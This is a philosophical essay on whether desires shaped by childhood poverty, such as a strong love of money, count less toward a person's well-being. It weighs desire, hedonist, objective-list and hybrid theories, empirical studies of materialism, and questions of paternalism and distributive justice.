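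Enoch adds several qualifications. Autonomy comes in degrees, so a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the larger the part it played. A person can also make a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding how it arose and still endorsing it. And the injustice itself must help explain the preference; it is not enough that an unjust act caused it. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and kept for years in a room with little but a piano. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping caused this preference, but Enoch thinks it is still his own, because the injustice of his confinement had nothing to do with his fondness for the piano.

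The implications for the woman are unclear. Enoch discusses someone who settles for very little because of poverty, and says the preference is not autonomous if the hardship was also an injustice. On that basis, the woman's desire would lack autonomy if her family was poor because an employer had cheated her father of his wages. But her case is also like the piano case. The coins attracted her because the flat was cold, and it would have been just as cold if a flood had ruined her father's business. Enoch admits that he can't say exactly which causal routes count.

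The tests also disagree about other people:

| Person | Would accept how the desire arose | Endorses the desire now | Free of the wrong kind of unjust influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy, who condemns her parents | Probably not | Yes | Only if she has since made the desire her own |
| The kidnapped pianist | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| The wife who goes hungry | Yes | Yes | No |
| The woman, if glad of what poverty taught her | Yes | Yes | Depends on why her family was poor |
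| The woman, if she wishes she cared less about money | Probably not | No | Depends on why her family was poor |

Whichever test we choose, we still need a reason to think that a desire which fails it contributes less to a person's good. Suppose two girls grow up in equally cold flats, one because a dishonest employer kept her father's wages and the other because her father lost his business to a flood. As adults, they want wealth equally strongly and are equally comfortable financially. It would be strange if another thousand pounds did the flood victim more good merely because nobody had wronged her.

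Enoch himself doubts that a desire's history matters in this way. If preferences are like itches, he says, their history is irrelevant, since an itch gives someone a reason to scratch regardless of its cause. If preferences are more like judgements about what is worth having, their history may matter more. But a theory that relies on such judgements already accepts that there are facts about what is worth having, and it is then unclear why the theory shouldn't appeal to those facts directly. He thinks the main drawback of a non-autonomous preference is that someone who acts on it gains none of the value of being the author of her own life. So taking an extra shift might not make the woman any more self-governing, but the wages could still be good for her.

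Pettigrew (2024) challenges Enoch's proposal too. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* describes a gay man who prides himself on solving his own problems. He can't overcome the homophobia around him alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists, and over time comes to value working with others for its own sake. Oppression produced this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices lack autonomy. The example is convincing, although Enoch could reply that the man has since made the preference his own.

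Pettigrew also argues that Enoch's account threatens to be circular. Whether a society is unjust may depend partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, and on whether those preferences are suspect. If preferences are suspect only when injustice produced them, there may be no fact about whether the society is unjust or the preferences are suspect. This is a problem when men and women are content with the different roles their society has taught them to want. It is less of a problem for childhood poverty, because we don't need to know what a child prefers to say that she should not have to sleep in a freezing room.

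In his more recent post for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew suggests that how an injustice shapes a desire matters, as well as the injustice itself. He contrasts Holt with someone whose family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. To stay out of trouble, she came to care only about what other people wanted, and so she gives away an ornament. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to accept it, because the threat of punishment left her so little room to decide what to care about.

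This seems a better way to tell whether a desire is someone's own. If the woman's father hit her whenever she spent a penny, and she learned to love saving because it kept her safe, her love of money is less her own than if she had watched the meter and drawn her own conclusions. But Pettigrew is asking when others may rely on someone's consent. In his 2024 paper he declined to say whether satisfying a non-autonomous preference adds to a person's well-being, and what he says about mechanisms does not settle it. If the frightened saver now enjoys watching her savings grow, it is not obvious that she benefits less than someone who learned to enjoy it freely.

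### Does it matter that the desire adapted?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the examples are troubling. One way to test his claim is to keep a preference the same and change its history. If the hungry wife had stopped eating properly because fasting was in fashion, she would be just as undernourished.

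The same goes for inflated desires. If a man from a rich family wants wealth as much as the woman does, and it is not a mistake for him to give up his weekends for money he hardly needs, her early poverty does not seem to make it a mistake for her. Dorsey's point is therefore at least as strong against the argument from origin as against the usual complaints about adaptive preferences. It does not rule out that poverty often causes desires that are mistaken for other reasons.

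Breakey defends some adaptive preferences more positively. He distinguishes several ways people adjust to what they can't have. One is sour grapes, which he considers irrational because being unable to reach grapes is no evidence that they are sour. Another, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation after the Stoics and Epicureans, is to stop wanting something because wanting it makes one unhappy. He thinks this is reasonable because it spares people disappointment and anxiety, can prompt them to think about what is worthwhile, and gives them more control over their lives, since nobody can hold power over them by withholding something they don't want.

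His distinction also applies to desires that grow. If the woman reasons that because she had to care about money, it must be the most important thing in anyone's life, she makes the fox's mistake in reverse. She doesn't make this mistake if she loves money without making any claim about what other people should love.

The Hellenistic argument could count for or against her desire. The woman can reasonably expect her savings to increase, and Breakey says that people can reasonably let their desire for something grow when they have good reason to expect it. But if she always wants more than she has, she would probably be calmer if she wanted less. By Enoch's standard, these are reasons for or against having the desire, and they don't establish how good more wealth would be for her. A person can have excellent reasons to stop wanting something that would be very good for her. For example, someone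 who can't have children may be happier if she stops longing for them.

When disabled people say that they are happy as they are, others sometimes dismiss this as an adaptive preference. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, points out that this can beg the question. Saying that they have merely adapted to something bad assumes that disability is bad for them, which they deny. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) describes the opposite risk, that if we take all such statements at face value, we may fail to recognise injustices people have become used to.

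People can beg the question about money in the same way. A friend who tells the woman "you only want more because you were poor" may be right about the cause. But if he means it as a criticism, he assumes that someone in her position should not want money so much. To support that, he has to point to her pension and her weekends, and once he does, her childhood adds little to his case.

### What is left of premise 3

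Of the versions of premise 3 considered so far, the original discounts far too much. The versions about autonomy identify desires that may not be a person's own, but do not show that satisfying those desires is worth less to her. A more modest version survives:

3*. If what keeps a desire strong does not respond to the value of the desired object, the desire's strength is not good evidence of how much the person would benefit from getting that object.

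Together with the revised premise 2, this means we can't infer from the strength of the woman's desire, which is 6, that another thousand pounds would do her that much good. Nor can we infer that the right figure is 2, or 0. The boy who drew 43 from a hat should count the sheep, not conclude that the field is empty. Similarly, the critic has to find out how much good more wealth would do the woman, and it might be a great deal.

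This version does not discredit a love of brass bands or tennis. Most people enjoy the things they have a taste for, however they acquired it, so the strength of a taste is usually some evidence of how much they will enjoy satisfying it. This evidence is missing when how much someone wants a thing no longer predicts how much they will enjoy it, as may be true of someone who can't resist an extra shift but feels nothing on payday. The evidence could be present or missing whether or not the person was ever poor.

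Premise 3* gives a desire theorist no reason to discount anything. She thinks the strength of the woman's desire determines how large the benefit is, rather than being evidence of it. The theorist can therefore accept everything the critic says about the coin meter and still count the desire at 6. To change her mind, the critic would have to argue that satisfying a strong desire can do a person little good, wherever the desire came from.

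## Is a person better off when an inflated desire is satisfied?

Suppose the woman has several years of work left and could spend them in two ways. In life A she keeps taking extra shifts, grows rich and loses touch with most of her friends. In life B she gives up the extra shifts, stays comfortable and sees her friends often. We can score each life from 0 to 1 for how fully it satisfies her desires for wealth and for friendship:

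| | Wealth | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Life A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Life B | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that she wants wealth for its own sake at strength 8 and friendship at strength 5. (This is a new scale, because these desires concern the rest of her life and not just another thousand pounds.) If we multiply each score by the strength of the desire and add the results, life A is better for her:

A = 8 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3 = 8.7

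B = 8 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.9 = 7.7

Now suppose that after a comfortable childhood she would have wanted wealth only at strength 5. If we count her desire at that strength, life B is better:

A = 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3 = 6.0

B = 5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.9 = 6.5

The two lives are equally good when the weight on wealth, w, is 6:

0.9w + 1.5 = 0.4w + 4.5

0.5w = 3

A critic therefore has to remove more than 2 of the excess 3 to change the answer. If he removed half of the excess, the desire would count at 6.5, and life A would still be better for her by 0.25. So two people could agree that the desire should be discounted and still disagree about which life is better for her.

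The weight on friendship matters too. Life A has 0.5 more wealth and 0.6 less friendship, so it scores higher only if the weight on wealth is more than 1.2 times the weight on friendship. If growing up poor also taught the woman to do without friends, and she would otherwise have wanted friendship at strength 7, then correcting that desire alone would put life B ahead, 9.5 to 9.3.

### What the numbers assume

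The calculation assumes that desires have strengths we can measure. Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (2025) describes two views of what these strengths are. On the view more common among economists, people fundamentally have only preferences for some things over others. If those preferences also cover gambles and are consistent enough, we can work out numerical strengths from them.

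For example, we could offer the woman either a life with all the friendship she wants and no wealth beyond what she needs, or a gamble. If she wins the gamble, she gets all the wealth she wants but no friends. If she loses, she gets neither. If her desire for wealth has a strength of 8 and her desire for friendship a strength of 5, she should find the two options equally attractive when her chance of winning is 62.5%, because 0.625 × 8 = 5. In practice she might refuse to gamble with her friendships at any odds. Her answer would also reflect everything she could do with the money, unless she managed to ignore that.

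Barrett prefers the view, more common among philosophers, that the strength of a desire is a basic psychological fact. On this view, the person's choices are only evidence of that strength. She might work every weekend from habit and want wealth less than her behaviour suggests. But if strengths only summarise preferences, there is no further fact for her choices to misrepresent, and anyone who counts her desire at 5 is replacing her preferences with different ones.

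We have also assumed that equal increases in wealth count equally, although the step from 0.4 to 0.5 might matter more to her than the step from 0.8 to 0.9. We added the two results, but she may need friends to enjoy being rich. And we used the same desire strengths for both lives, although each life might change how strongly she wants things. After a few years of seeing her friends every weekend, she might want their company much more.

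### Counting her actual desires

Heathwood sets out a simple desire theory on which we add up a person's satisfied intrinsic desires, weighted by strength, and subtract the frustrated ones. On this theory, the woman's desire for wealth counts at its full strength of 8, so life A is better.

The usual objection is that people want things that are bad for them. Heathwood answers it as he does the cherry pie case, and adds that the theory can itself explain why such things are bad overall. The allergic reaction frustrates many of the man's other desires, and the theory includes those frustrations in the sum. Similarly, if the woman takes an extra shift and misses a friend's birthday, the theory counts the missed birthday against the shift without having to treat the wages as worthless.

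Heathwood also discusses desires with a dubious origin. Someone who watches advertisements late at night may end up longing for a gadget that cuts hair with a vacuum cleaner. If he no longer wants it when it arrives, getting it does him no good, because Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only while the person still has that desire. But if he is pleased with the gadget and goes on wanting it, Heathwood thinks he is better off. On this view, a desire is not defective just because an objectionable process produced it, and the same would apply to a desire produced by childhood poverty.

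His requirement that the desire persist could still reduce the value of life A. Perhaps the woman wants to be wealthy, in which case a large balance can satisfy her desire for years. But perhaps what she wants is always to have more than she has now. No balance can satisfy that desire while she has it, since whatever she has, she wants more. The score of 0.9 for wealth would then be far too high. If it fell below 0.775, life B would be better even with her desire at full strength:

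8 × 0.775 + 1.5 = 7.7

So a desire theorist who refuses to discount the woman's desire still needs to find out exactly what she wants. Barrett would also ask for whose sake she wants it. He proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it for her own sake, which is different from desiring it for its own sake. The woman might want wealth as an end, but for the sake of her mother, who spent years asking neighbours for loans. On Barrett's proposal, becoming rich would then satisfy an intrinsic desire without contributing to the woman's own good.

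Many people will still find life A rather sad. Heathwood explains such reactions by saying we judge lives by several standards. Someone who spends his life throwing a ball against a wall may be well off, although his life contains little excellence. A terrorist who delights in his victims' suffering may be well off too, and Heathwood thinks this is part of what outrages us. By the same reasoning, life A may be good for the woman but lack generosity or achievement.

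This explanation is convincing for the terrorist, because nobody objects to his life mainly out of concern for him. It is less convincing for the woman, because a friend who hopes she will choose life B may care little about how admirable her life is and think that she would be better off. Heathwood could reply that we also want the people we love to live admirably, and that we are bad at telling this wish apart from the wish that they be well off. The friend's view is still some evidence against counting the desire in full.

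Heathwood thinks his simple theory is probably false, because it implies that people benefit when their desires about distant events are satisfied without their knowledge. He aims to show that defective desires do not refute it.

### Becoming better off by wanting more

In the first calculation, life A was worth 8.7 with a desire for wealth of strength 8, but with a desire of strength 5 it was worth only 6.0. On the desire theory, the inflated desire makes the same rich life 2.7 better for the woman. On this theory, if her parents had known that she would be rich, they could have given her a better adulthood by raising her in poverty so that she would want money more. They would also have had to consider the misery of a poor childhood, but it would be strange to count the lasting love of money as a benefit that partly made up for it.

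The philosopher Richard Arneson, who favours an objective-list theory, points out that if a person's good consists in getting what she wants, as desire theories hold, we can increase it either by giving her what she wants or by changing her desires to suit what she will get. He thinks this troubles us because we believe some things are worth more than others, whether or not anyone wants them. Changing someone's desires so that they are easier to satisfy may leave her with less of what is worth having.

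In his best-known example, as Heathwood reports it, Parfit offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. He will supply as much of the drug as you need. If we add up satisfied desires, you should accept, but Parfit believes few people would. The woman is in a somewhat similar position if poverty gave her a lasting desire for money and she has since had plenty of it.

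Some desire theorists reply that only desires a person wants to have count toward that person's good. This excludes the addict's craving if he wishes he were free of it, but includes the woman's love of money if she is glad to have it. Heathwood objects that many people never think about whether they want their desires, and they can still have good lives.

Parfit thought the example favoured judging a person's good by what she wants for her life as a whole. The woman might prefer life B as a whole even if it would satisfy fewer of her desires, weighted by strength. On this view, her preference can override her cravings, which it could not do if her desires were simply added up. But if she prefers life A as a whole because she loves money, the theory provides no independent check on that preference.

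Heathwood suggests counting only desires whose objects genuinely appeal to the person, not mere dispositions to pursue something. On this view, if the woman finds extra shifts irresistible but feels nothing when the wages arrive, her desire may not count at all. If her growing savings delight her, it counts at 8. This distinction seems better than one based on childhood, because the two cases look different even if poverty produced both desires.

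We can also test Arneson's explanation by changing what the person comes to want. Most people would call it a gift if a parent gave a child a lasting love of music and she went on to hear plenty of it. They would be less impressed by a lasting love of bank balances. If music is more worth having than a bank balance, that explains the difference. But music also tends to bring pleasure and company, so a hedonist can explain the difference without saying that music is worth anything for its own sake.

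### The cost of frustration

So far we have added up satisfactions without subtracting frustrations. Suppose we treat the unsatisfied share of a desire as a loss of the same strength. If w is the strength of the desire and s the share that a life satisfies, the desire contributes:

ws − w(1 − s) = w(2s − 1)

The two lives then compare as follows:

A = 8 × 0.8 + 5 × (−0.4) = 4.4

B = 8 × (−0.2) + 5 × 0.8 = 2.4

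This doubles the difference between the lives and leaves the turning point at 6, but it changes the value of losing a desire. In life B, the desire for wealth is less than half satisfied and makes the woman's life 1.6 worse. If she stopped wanting wealth for its own sake, life B would rise from 2.4 to 4.0, still slightly below life A. If she also came to want friendship at strength 6 instead of 5, life B would reach 4.8 and be the better life.

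It therefore matters whether the woman's desire weakens or we merely give it less weight. If we count her desire for wealth at 5 while its strength stays at 8, she is just as frustrated as before. On the desire theory, frustration is bad for her even if she feels no distress. Hedonists count only the distress, but they too have to count it in full.

Wanting less does not always improve a life either. If we count only satisfied desires, losing the desire for wealth makes both lives worse, since there is less to satisfy. If we also count frustrated desires against a life, losing it makes life B better but life A worse, because in life A the desire is mostly satisfied. A desire theorist might therefore advise a rich woman to keep her love of money and a less rich one to get over it, while an objective-list theorist might give both the same advice.

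### Counting what she enjoys

For a hedonist, the strength of the woman's desire matters only if it affects her pleasure and pain. Suppose that as much wealth as she wants would bring her 3 units of enjoyment, and as much friendship as she wants would bring her 6. Then life B is clearly better:

A = 3 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.5

B = 3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.9 = 6.6

The difference is 2.1. If longing for more money would make life B worse by more than that, the hedonist should recommend life A. So the inflated desire can still affect which life is better for her, because leaving it unsatisfied could make her miserable.

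Brandt was an early advocate of a desire theory but later preferred a happiness theory. One of his objections to desire theories, which Heathwood quotes, is that desires change over time. Heathwood gives the example of someone who has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but is strongly averse to it when the day comes. It doesn't seem to be in his interest to jump just because he used to want to. Similarly, the woman might spend her thirties longing to be rich at sixty, but at sixty prefer to have her weekends free. A desire theorist has to say how much the earlier longing counts, while a hedonist only has to ask how happy she is in each period.

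The objection doesn't rule out every desire theory. Heathwood requires that a person still want a thing when she has it, so satisfying an outdated longing doesn't count toward her good. But Brandt's change of view helps with the person who was poor from birth, whose love of money would not weaken whatever facts she learned. A happiness theorist can call her desire rational and still deny that more money is good for her if it makes her no happier.

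Hedonism has its own difficulties. Suppose a fault in her bank's computer adds a zero to the balance on the woman's screen, and she dies without finding out. She might have been as happy as if the money were real. A hedonist would say that her life went just as well for her, although she wanted to be rich and wasn't. Heathwood also observes that if someone knows what pleasure is like and wants other things more, getting those things is plausibly better for her. The woman might say this about wealth.

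The two theories may disagree less than they seem to. Heathwood's preferred version of the desire theory counts desires that a person believes she has satisfied, so it agrees with hedonism about the faulty screen. He also argues that pleasure is best explained in terms of desire, and that the most plausible forms of hedonism and desire theory are equivalent. If he is right, a woman who sees her balance, wants it to be that high and believes it is that high is enjoying it. A critic who says the money brings her no pleasure would then need to show that she does not really want what she sees on the screen.

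### Counting what is worth having

Objective-list theories usually favour life B, since friendship is normally on the list and wealth is not. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* also puts accomplishment and pleasure on a typical list, so the woman's savings can still benefit her indirectly. Building a fortune from nothing might be an accomplishment, and she might take pleasure in it. An objective-list theorist would have to judge whether these goods outweigh the friendships she loses, because the list alone does not determine how much each good counts.

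*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* points out that when people say "this is good for you whether you like it or not", they are usually talking about a means to something the person does want. A patient may hate her medicine but want to be well. Similarly, the woman may not want to turn down a shift, but doing so could be good for her because it would let her keep a friend she does want.

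*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* defends a hybrid theory on which something is part of a person's good only if it is an instance of an objective good and satisfies one of her desires. She need not want the particular thing, as long as she wants the kind of good it belongs to. For instance, a song she has never heard can be good for her if she wants aesthetic experience. One of the paper's main examples of a defective desire is the desire for money. The paper argues that full information would not always remove such a desire, using the example of Donald Trump, who seems to know all the relevant facts about money already and still want it.

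On this theory, wealth as such is not part of the woman's good, however much she wants it. Her savings can be part of her good if they are an accomplishment and she wants to accomplish things. But the theory covers only which things are part of her good, not how much each contributes, so it does not settle whether an accomplishment is better for her if she wants it more.

We could fill this gap by multiplying the strength of a desire by the value of its object. Suppose that, as a source of independence, additional wealth has a quarter of the value of friendship:

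A = 8 × ¼ × 0.9 + 5 × 1 × 0.3 = 3.3

B = 8 × ¼ × 0.4 + 5 × 1 × 0.9 = 5.3

The strength that childhood poverty adds to her desire for wealth still makes some difference, but life A would be better only if that desire had a strength of more than 24. On a version like this, the worth of wealth limits how much an inflated desire can distort the result.

Hybrid theories also face a problem when early deprivation removes a desire. If a lonely childhood left someone with no desire for friendship, these theories imply that friendship would not be part of her good. Objectivists find this kind of conclusion implausible, particularly for a good like health. A hybrid theorist can ignore an inflated desire for money, but may have no direct way to say that someone lacks something when hardship has removed her desire for it.

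The theories give these verdicts on the two lives:

| Theory | Better life for her | What the extra strength does |
|---|---|---|
| Actual desires, added up | A | Counts in full |
| Desires about her life as a whole | Whichever she prefers | Counts if it affects that preference |
| Informed desires | A if she would still want wealth at more than 6, and friendship at 5 | Counts as far as it would survive the facts |
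| Hedonism | B, if the pleasures are as above | Counts only through enjoyment and distress |
| Objective list | Probably B | Counts only through its effects on things on the list |
| Hybrid | Probably B | Counts little or not at all |

No theory in the table discounts the desire because poverty caused it.

### Do people who want wealth fare worse?

People who care a lot about money have slightly lower well-being on average, and a critic might hope that this settles the matter. Dittmar, Bond and colleagues combined 753 results from 259 samples in *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being* (2014). The correlation between materialism and well-being was −0.19 on the most widely used scales, which cover a broad range of materialist values and beliefs. It was between −0.08 and −0.11 on measures of how much people cared about money alone.

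These relationships are weak. If scores on both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.19 means that the more materialistic of two randomly chosen people will have the lower well-being about 56 times in 100. With a correlation of −0.10, this happens about 53 times in 100. Correlations in individual studies also varied widely, from −0.67 to 0.38.

The weaker results are more relevant to the woman. Dittmar and colleagues expected the broad scales to show a stronger relationship because they measure materialism more completely. But the broad scales also include questions about whether people would be happier if they could afford more things, and unhappy people have more reason to say yes, whether or not they value wealth for its own sake. Measures of money alone, such as questions about how important it is to be very well off financially, partly avoid this problem, but they don't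 isolate an intrinsic desire either.

The relationship also depends on what researchers mean by well-being. It was strongest for risky behaviour, such as heavy drinking or compulsive buying, and for negative views of oneself, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.44. It was weaker for life satisfaction and negative feelings, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.15. A careful saver is unlikely to be a compulsive shopper, so the strongest results may have little to do with her.

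The effect on friendship matters more for the choice between lives A and B. In *Breaking the loop*, Moldes, Zaleskiewicz and Gąsiorowska (2025) combined 72 studies of materialism and social well-being, which includes loneliness and satisfaction with relationships. Among 44,376 people the correlation was −0.18, and it was stronger in children and adolescents. They conclude that the effects run in both directions. Caring about wealth may damage relationships, and people with poor relationships may turn to wealth. If the woman loves money because she is lonely, giving up her extra shifts will not by itself give her the friendships of life B.

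Studies that ignore income can't tell us whether people suffer from wanting money or from not having it. *Valuing Versus Having* (Pfund, Willroth and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 3,767 Americans aged 30 to 84 to try to separate the two. Participants chose the five things that mattered most for a good life from a list of 17. Among them, 36.7% chose "enough money to meet basic needs" and 15.5% chose extra money or disposable income.

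People with higher incomes had greater life satisfaction and sense of purpose and fewer negative feelings, though they did not have better relationships or more positive feelings. But after accounting for income, age, sex, marriage and household size, Pfund and colleagues found that people who chose either kind of money scored worse on all nine measures of well-being. In *If you think money is important for living a good life*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Pfund concludes that money works better as a tool for pursuing happiness than as the goal itself.

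A correlation between valuing extra money and faring worse does not show that valuing it is a mistake. People who said that a good life requires enough money for food and rent also fared worse, though their view is sensible. Their household incomes were about $17,000 lower than those of people who did not choose this answer, and the survey's measure of income may have missed debts or insecure work.

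Another difficulty is that anyone who chose extra money on the checklist had one fewer choice left for things like faith or "loving and caring for myself". The people who chose money may have fared worse because they cared less about something else. But the woman could want wealth at strength 8 and still want her friends as much as anyone does.

Wanting wealth strongly is also different from having satisfied that desire. The people who strongly want wealth include both those who have it and those who lack it. Suppose that those who have it score 8 for well-being, those who lack it score 4, and people who care little about wealth score 7. If the first two groups are the same size, people who strongly want wealth average 6, a point below those who care little about it, even though those who have satisfied the desire score highest. To find out whether satisfying the desire is good for people,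 researchers would have to compare people who want wealth equally but have different amounts of it, and then follow them as their wealth changes.

Even an ideal study of this kind would not show which of the theories is correct. Researchers measure well-being with questions about feelings, satisfaction, relationships or purpose. A hedonist will care most about the feelings, and an objective-list theorist about the relationships. A desire theorist can treat low spirits as a sign that some desires are frustrated, but won't accept that low spirits alone make a person badly off.

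Experiments on changing people's goals may be more useful to someone like the woman. According to Pfund and colleagues, earlier experimental and long-term studies found that well-being improved in several respects as people became less materialistic. This gives some reason to expect that she would be happier if she cared less about money. It does not show that she would be happier with less money while she still cares about it as much as she does now.

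## What should other people and governments do about such desires?

Even if more wealth would do the woman little good, that does not entitle her brother to hide the letter offering her extra shifts. Discounting her desire means judging how much she would gain by satisfying it, and he needs further reasons to override her choice by stopping her from acting on it.

He would have to show that stopping her would leave her better off. Suppose he counts her desire for wealth at 2 and her desire for a free weekend at 4, so the weekend is worth 2 more to her than the shift. If discovering the deception makes her worse off by 3, he has harmed her even if he has weighed her desire for wealth correctly. He would also have to show that the decision is his to make, which it isn't, because she is a competent adult. Similarly, the mathematician who counts blades of grass may get nothing out of it, but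 that doesn't entitle anyone to force her to stop.

He can also tell her that she has enough, or refuse to mind her dog every Saturday. Refusing to help her takes less justification than getting in her way, because he may spend his Saturdays as he likes.

### Working it out together

Someone who suspects that a preference is harming a person usually knows less about her life than she does, so Khader would involve her in the judgement. According to the review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader wants public institutions to start from a vague idea of flourishing that needs little justification, then refine and apply it in discussion with the people concerned. Khader writes about women in the global South, but the reviewer says her arguments should hold for oppressed and deprived people anywhere.

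A nurse at a public clinic might learn that the woman works seven days a week, suspect that a poor childhood has left her unable to rest, and ask about it. The woman might explain that she sleeps well and that her Saturday shift is at a care home where she has friends. The nurse would then have learned something about what counts as rest and company for this patient, and would have no reason to ask further. Or the woman might admit that she has had chest pains and missed an appointment because of a shift. They would then have found a conflict between her work and something else she wants, and an evening appointment may solve it without changing how she feels about money.

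Most secure people who love money would not need Khader's procedure, because their desire does not threaten their basic flourishing. Where it does, discussing the desire can itself do harm. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but proposes that we stop grouping beliefs, choices, desires and values together as "preferences". Values are the most dangerous of these to try to change, because they are central to people's sense of who they are. The attempt may cause distress and leave people less able to act. Some communities also hold certain values sacred, and for their members, even deliberating about such a value violates it.

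So the nurse should find out why the woman has this desire. If the woman believes that her pension will run out, showing her a few figures may be enough. But if she promised her dying mother that nobody in the family would ever ask a neighbour for money again, asking her to weigh that promise against free weekends could itself hurt her.

### Two kinds of respect

Khader's approach is perfectionist, meaning it relies on an idea of what is good for people whether or not they want it. Terlazzo (2014) argues in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that perfectionist accounts fail to show people one of two kinds of respect. We show people "primary recognition respect" by letting them live according to their own convictions, and "secondary recognition respect" by treating them as authorities on their own good.

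She mainly criticizes Nussbaum. Nussbaum's list of capabilities can easily secure the primary kind, because a government that follows it offers people opportunities and lets them decline. But if the government also declares that the items on the list are what make a life human, it implies that anyone who sees no value in one of them has misunderstood her own life. That person can still act as she likes, but she may find it harder to believe that her plans are worth carrying out.

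Terlazzo holds governments to a stricter standard than individuals. Individuals may think that someone else's values are mistaken because they have freedom of conscience, whereas a government has no conscience to exercise and has obligations to all its citizens. It can still pass laws that some of them dislike. She contrasts the rule that each U.S. state has two senators, which merely lets people who disagree share a government, with the statement in the Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal, which is a claim that some beliefs about value are true.

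Her strongest argument concerns people who once lacked something and still see no value in it. If their preference counts as adaptive because of its content and its origin in deprivation, they can never make it respectable by thinking it over and can only give it up. Someone from a privileged background can hold the same preference and still count as an authority on it. The woman could be treated unfairly in the same way. A critic who discounts her love of money because of her childhood would still trust the man who grew up rich to judge his own desire for wealth, even though his is stronger (9, compared with her 6).

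In a note, Terlazzo says that perfectionism also undermines Khader's account, which she otherwise thinks excellent. Khader can reply that she does not impose a finished list of what flourishing involves, because the people concerned help to decide it. This reply works as long as the discussion ends in agreement. But if the woman hears everything the nurse has to say and still thinks wealth matters more than her health, the nurse has to decide whether to record a mistake or a difference of values, and Terlazzo's objection applies. Terlazzo accepts, however, that a state's other obligations may sometimes outweigh secondary respect, and that the problem is less serious for preferences that are not among a person's deepest convictions. The woman's love of money may be one of these, if it is only a habit of feeling.

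Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, proposes requirements for the options a person has, rather than judging what they end up wanting. The woman had very few options as a child, but she could now stop working weekends at any time, so her preference for working them looks like her own. One might doubt this if she has never been able to imagine a weekend off. The remedy would then be to invite her away for a weekend and accept her own judgment of whether she enjoyed it.

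### A friend, an adviser and an agency

On Terlazzo's view, a friend can tell the woman that she cares too much about money. He would be withholding admiration for her judgement, but he does not owe her that admiration. He should still find out what he is criticising. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026) recommends that doctors ask how a patient's preference came to make sense to her in the circumstances she has lived in, instead of assessing it in isolation. This advice would suit the friend too. He may discover that she is proud of her savings because nobody in her family had any before, and still think that she should come to the seaside.

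A financial adviser has less freedom, because she has hired him to make her richer. If she is anxious because she thinks her pension stops at seventy-five, he should show her that it doesn't. If she still wants more wealth, he should help her get it, and not invest her money, without telling her, as if her desire for wealth had strength 2. He can ask whether she has considered working less, since a good adviser asks what his clients want from their lives. But if he earns a percentage of her savings, he profits from her love of money, and she should be a little suspicious if he never asks.

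A state agency can restrict what the woman does without judging her desire. For example, it might limit care workers to 48 hours a week because tired staff give patients the wrong medicine. She may resent the rule, but it implies nothing about what is good for her. Terlazzo similarly argues that a state may ban drugs because they tend to lead to harm, without denying that taking them could have some value. If the agency instead limited her hours because people like her overvalue money, it would fail to show her secondary respect, even if the limit were the same.

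### Expensive tastes

So far the woman has asked only to be left alone. Her desire raises a different problem if it gives her a claim to other people's money.

Suppose a government has £600,000 to divide between her and a neighbour, and neither has anything else. She would be fully satisfied with £500,000 and he with £300,000. An equal split gives each of them £300,000, which satisfies him completely but gives her only 60% of what she wants. To satisfy them equally, the government has to give each 75% of what they want:

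her share = 0.75 × £500,000 = £375,000

his share = 0.75 × £300,000 = £225,000

If a comfortable childhood would have left her as easily satisfied as he is, her early poverty has cost him £75,000. A government that maximised total satisfaction might favour her as well, because she wants each additional pound more than he does.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used cases like this in 1981 to argue against trying to make people equally satisfied. He imagined someone who deliberately develops a taste for expensive things and then needs more money than others to be as satisfied as they are. Dworkin thought it unfair to make others pay for this. He proposed that people should have equal resources and decide how to use them, knowing what their plans will cost. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they did not have, which he was willing to treat rather like a disability. So the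 woman may have a claim to extra resources, but only if she wishes she didn't love money.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that Dworkin had drawn the line in the wrong place, and that it should depend on whether the person is responsible for the taste. He imagined Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is much cheaper. If Paul hates fishing and could not help becoming a photographer, Cohen would subsidise his hobby. Paul can have a claim even if he regrets only the cost of photography and not his love of it.

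Cohen's reply seems to favour the woman, because nobody chooses at the age of eight to love money. But he also asks whether a person could now get rid of the taste without too much difficulty. If she could weaken her desire by picturing the relevant facts for a few months, as Brandt hoped, she is partly responsible for keeping it. The person who was poor from birth, and whose love of money no fact would weaken, has a much stronger claim.

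Paul's complaint is also harder to make about money, because photography could become cheaper, while giving someone a thousand pounds will always cost a thousand pounds. And if the woman wants above all to have more than she has now, no payment will make her as satisfied as her neighbour. Even if Cohen's argument counts in her favour, it is only one consideration among others. She already has a house and a pension, and someone who can't afford heating has a stronger claim to public money, even if he has no expensive tastes.

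Childhood deprivation makes less difference to this dispute than one might expect. The man who grew up in luxury did not choose his upbringing either, so if he can't help wanting wealth at strength 9, Cohen's argument supports him on the same terms as the woman. Anyone who thinks she has a better claim must be relying on something other than her lack of responsibility for her desire.

### Compensation for the childhood itself

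The obvious difference between them is that she had a bad childhood and he didn't. Perhaps someone owes her something for the cold flat, and not for what she now wants. These claims are worth separating because they lead to different payments.

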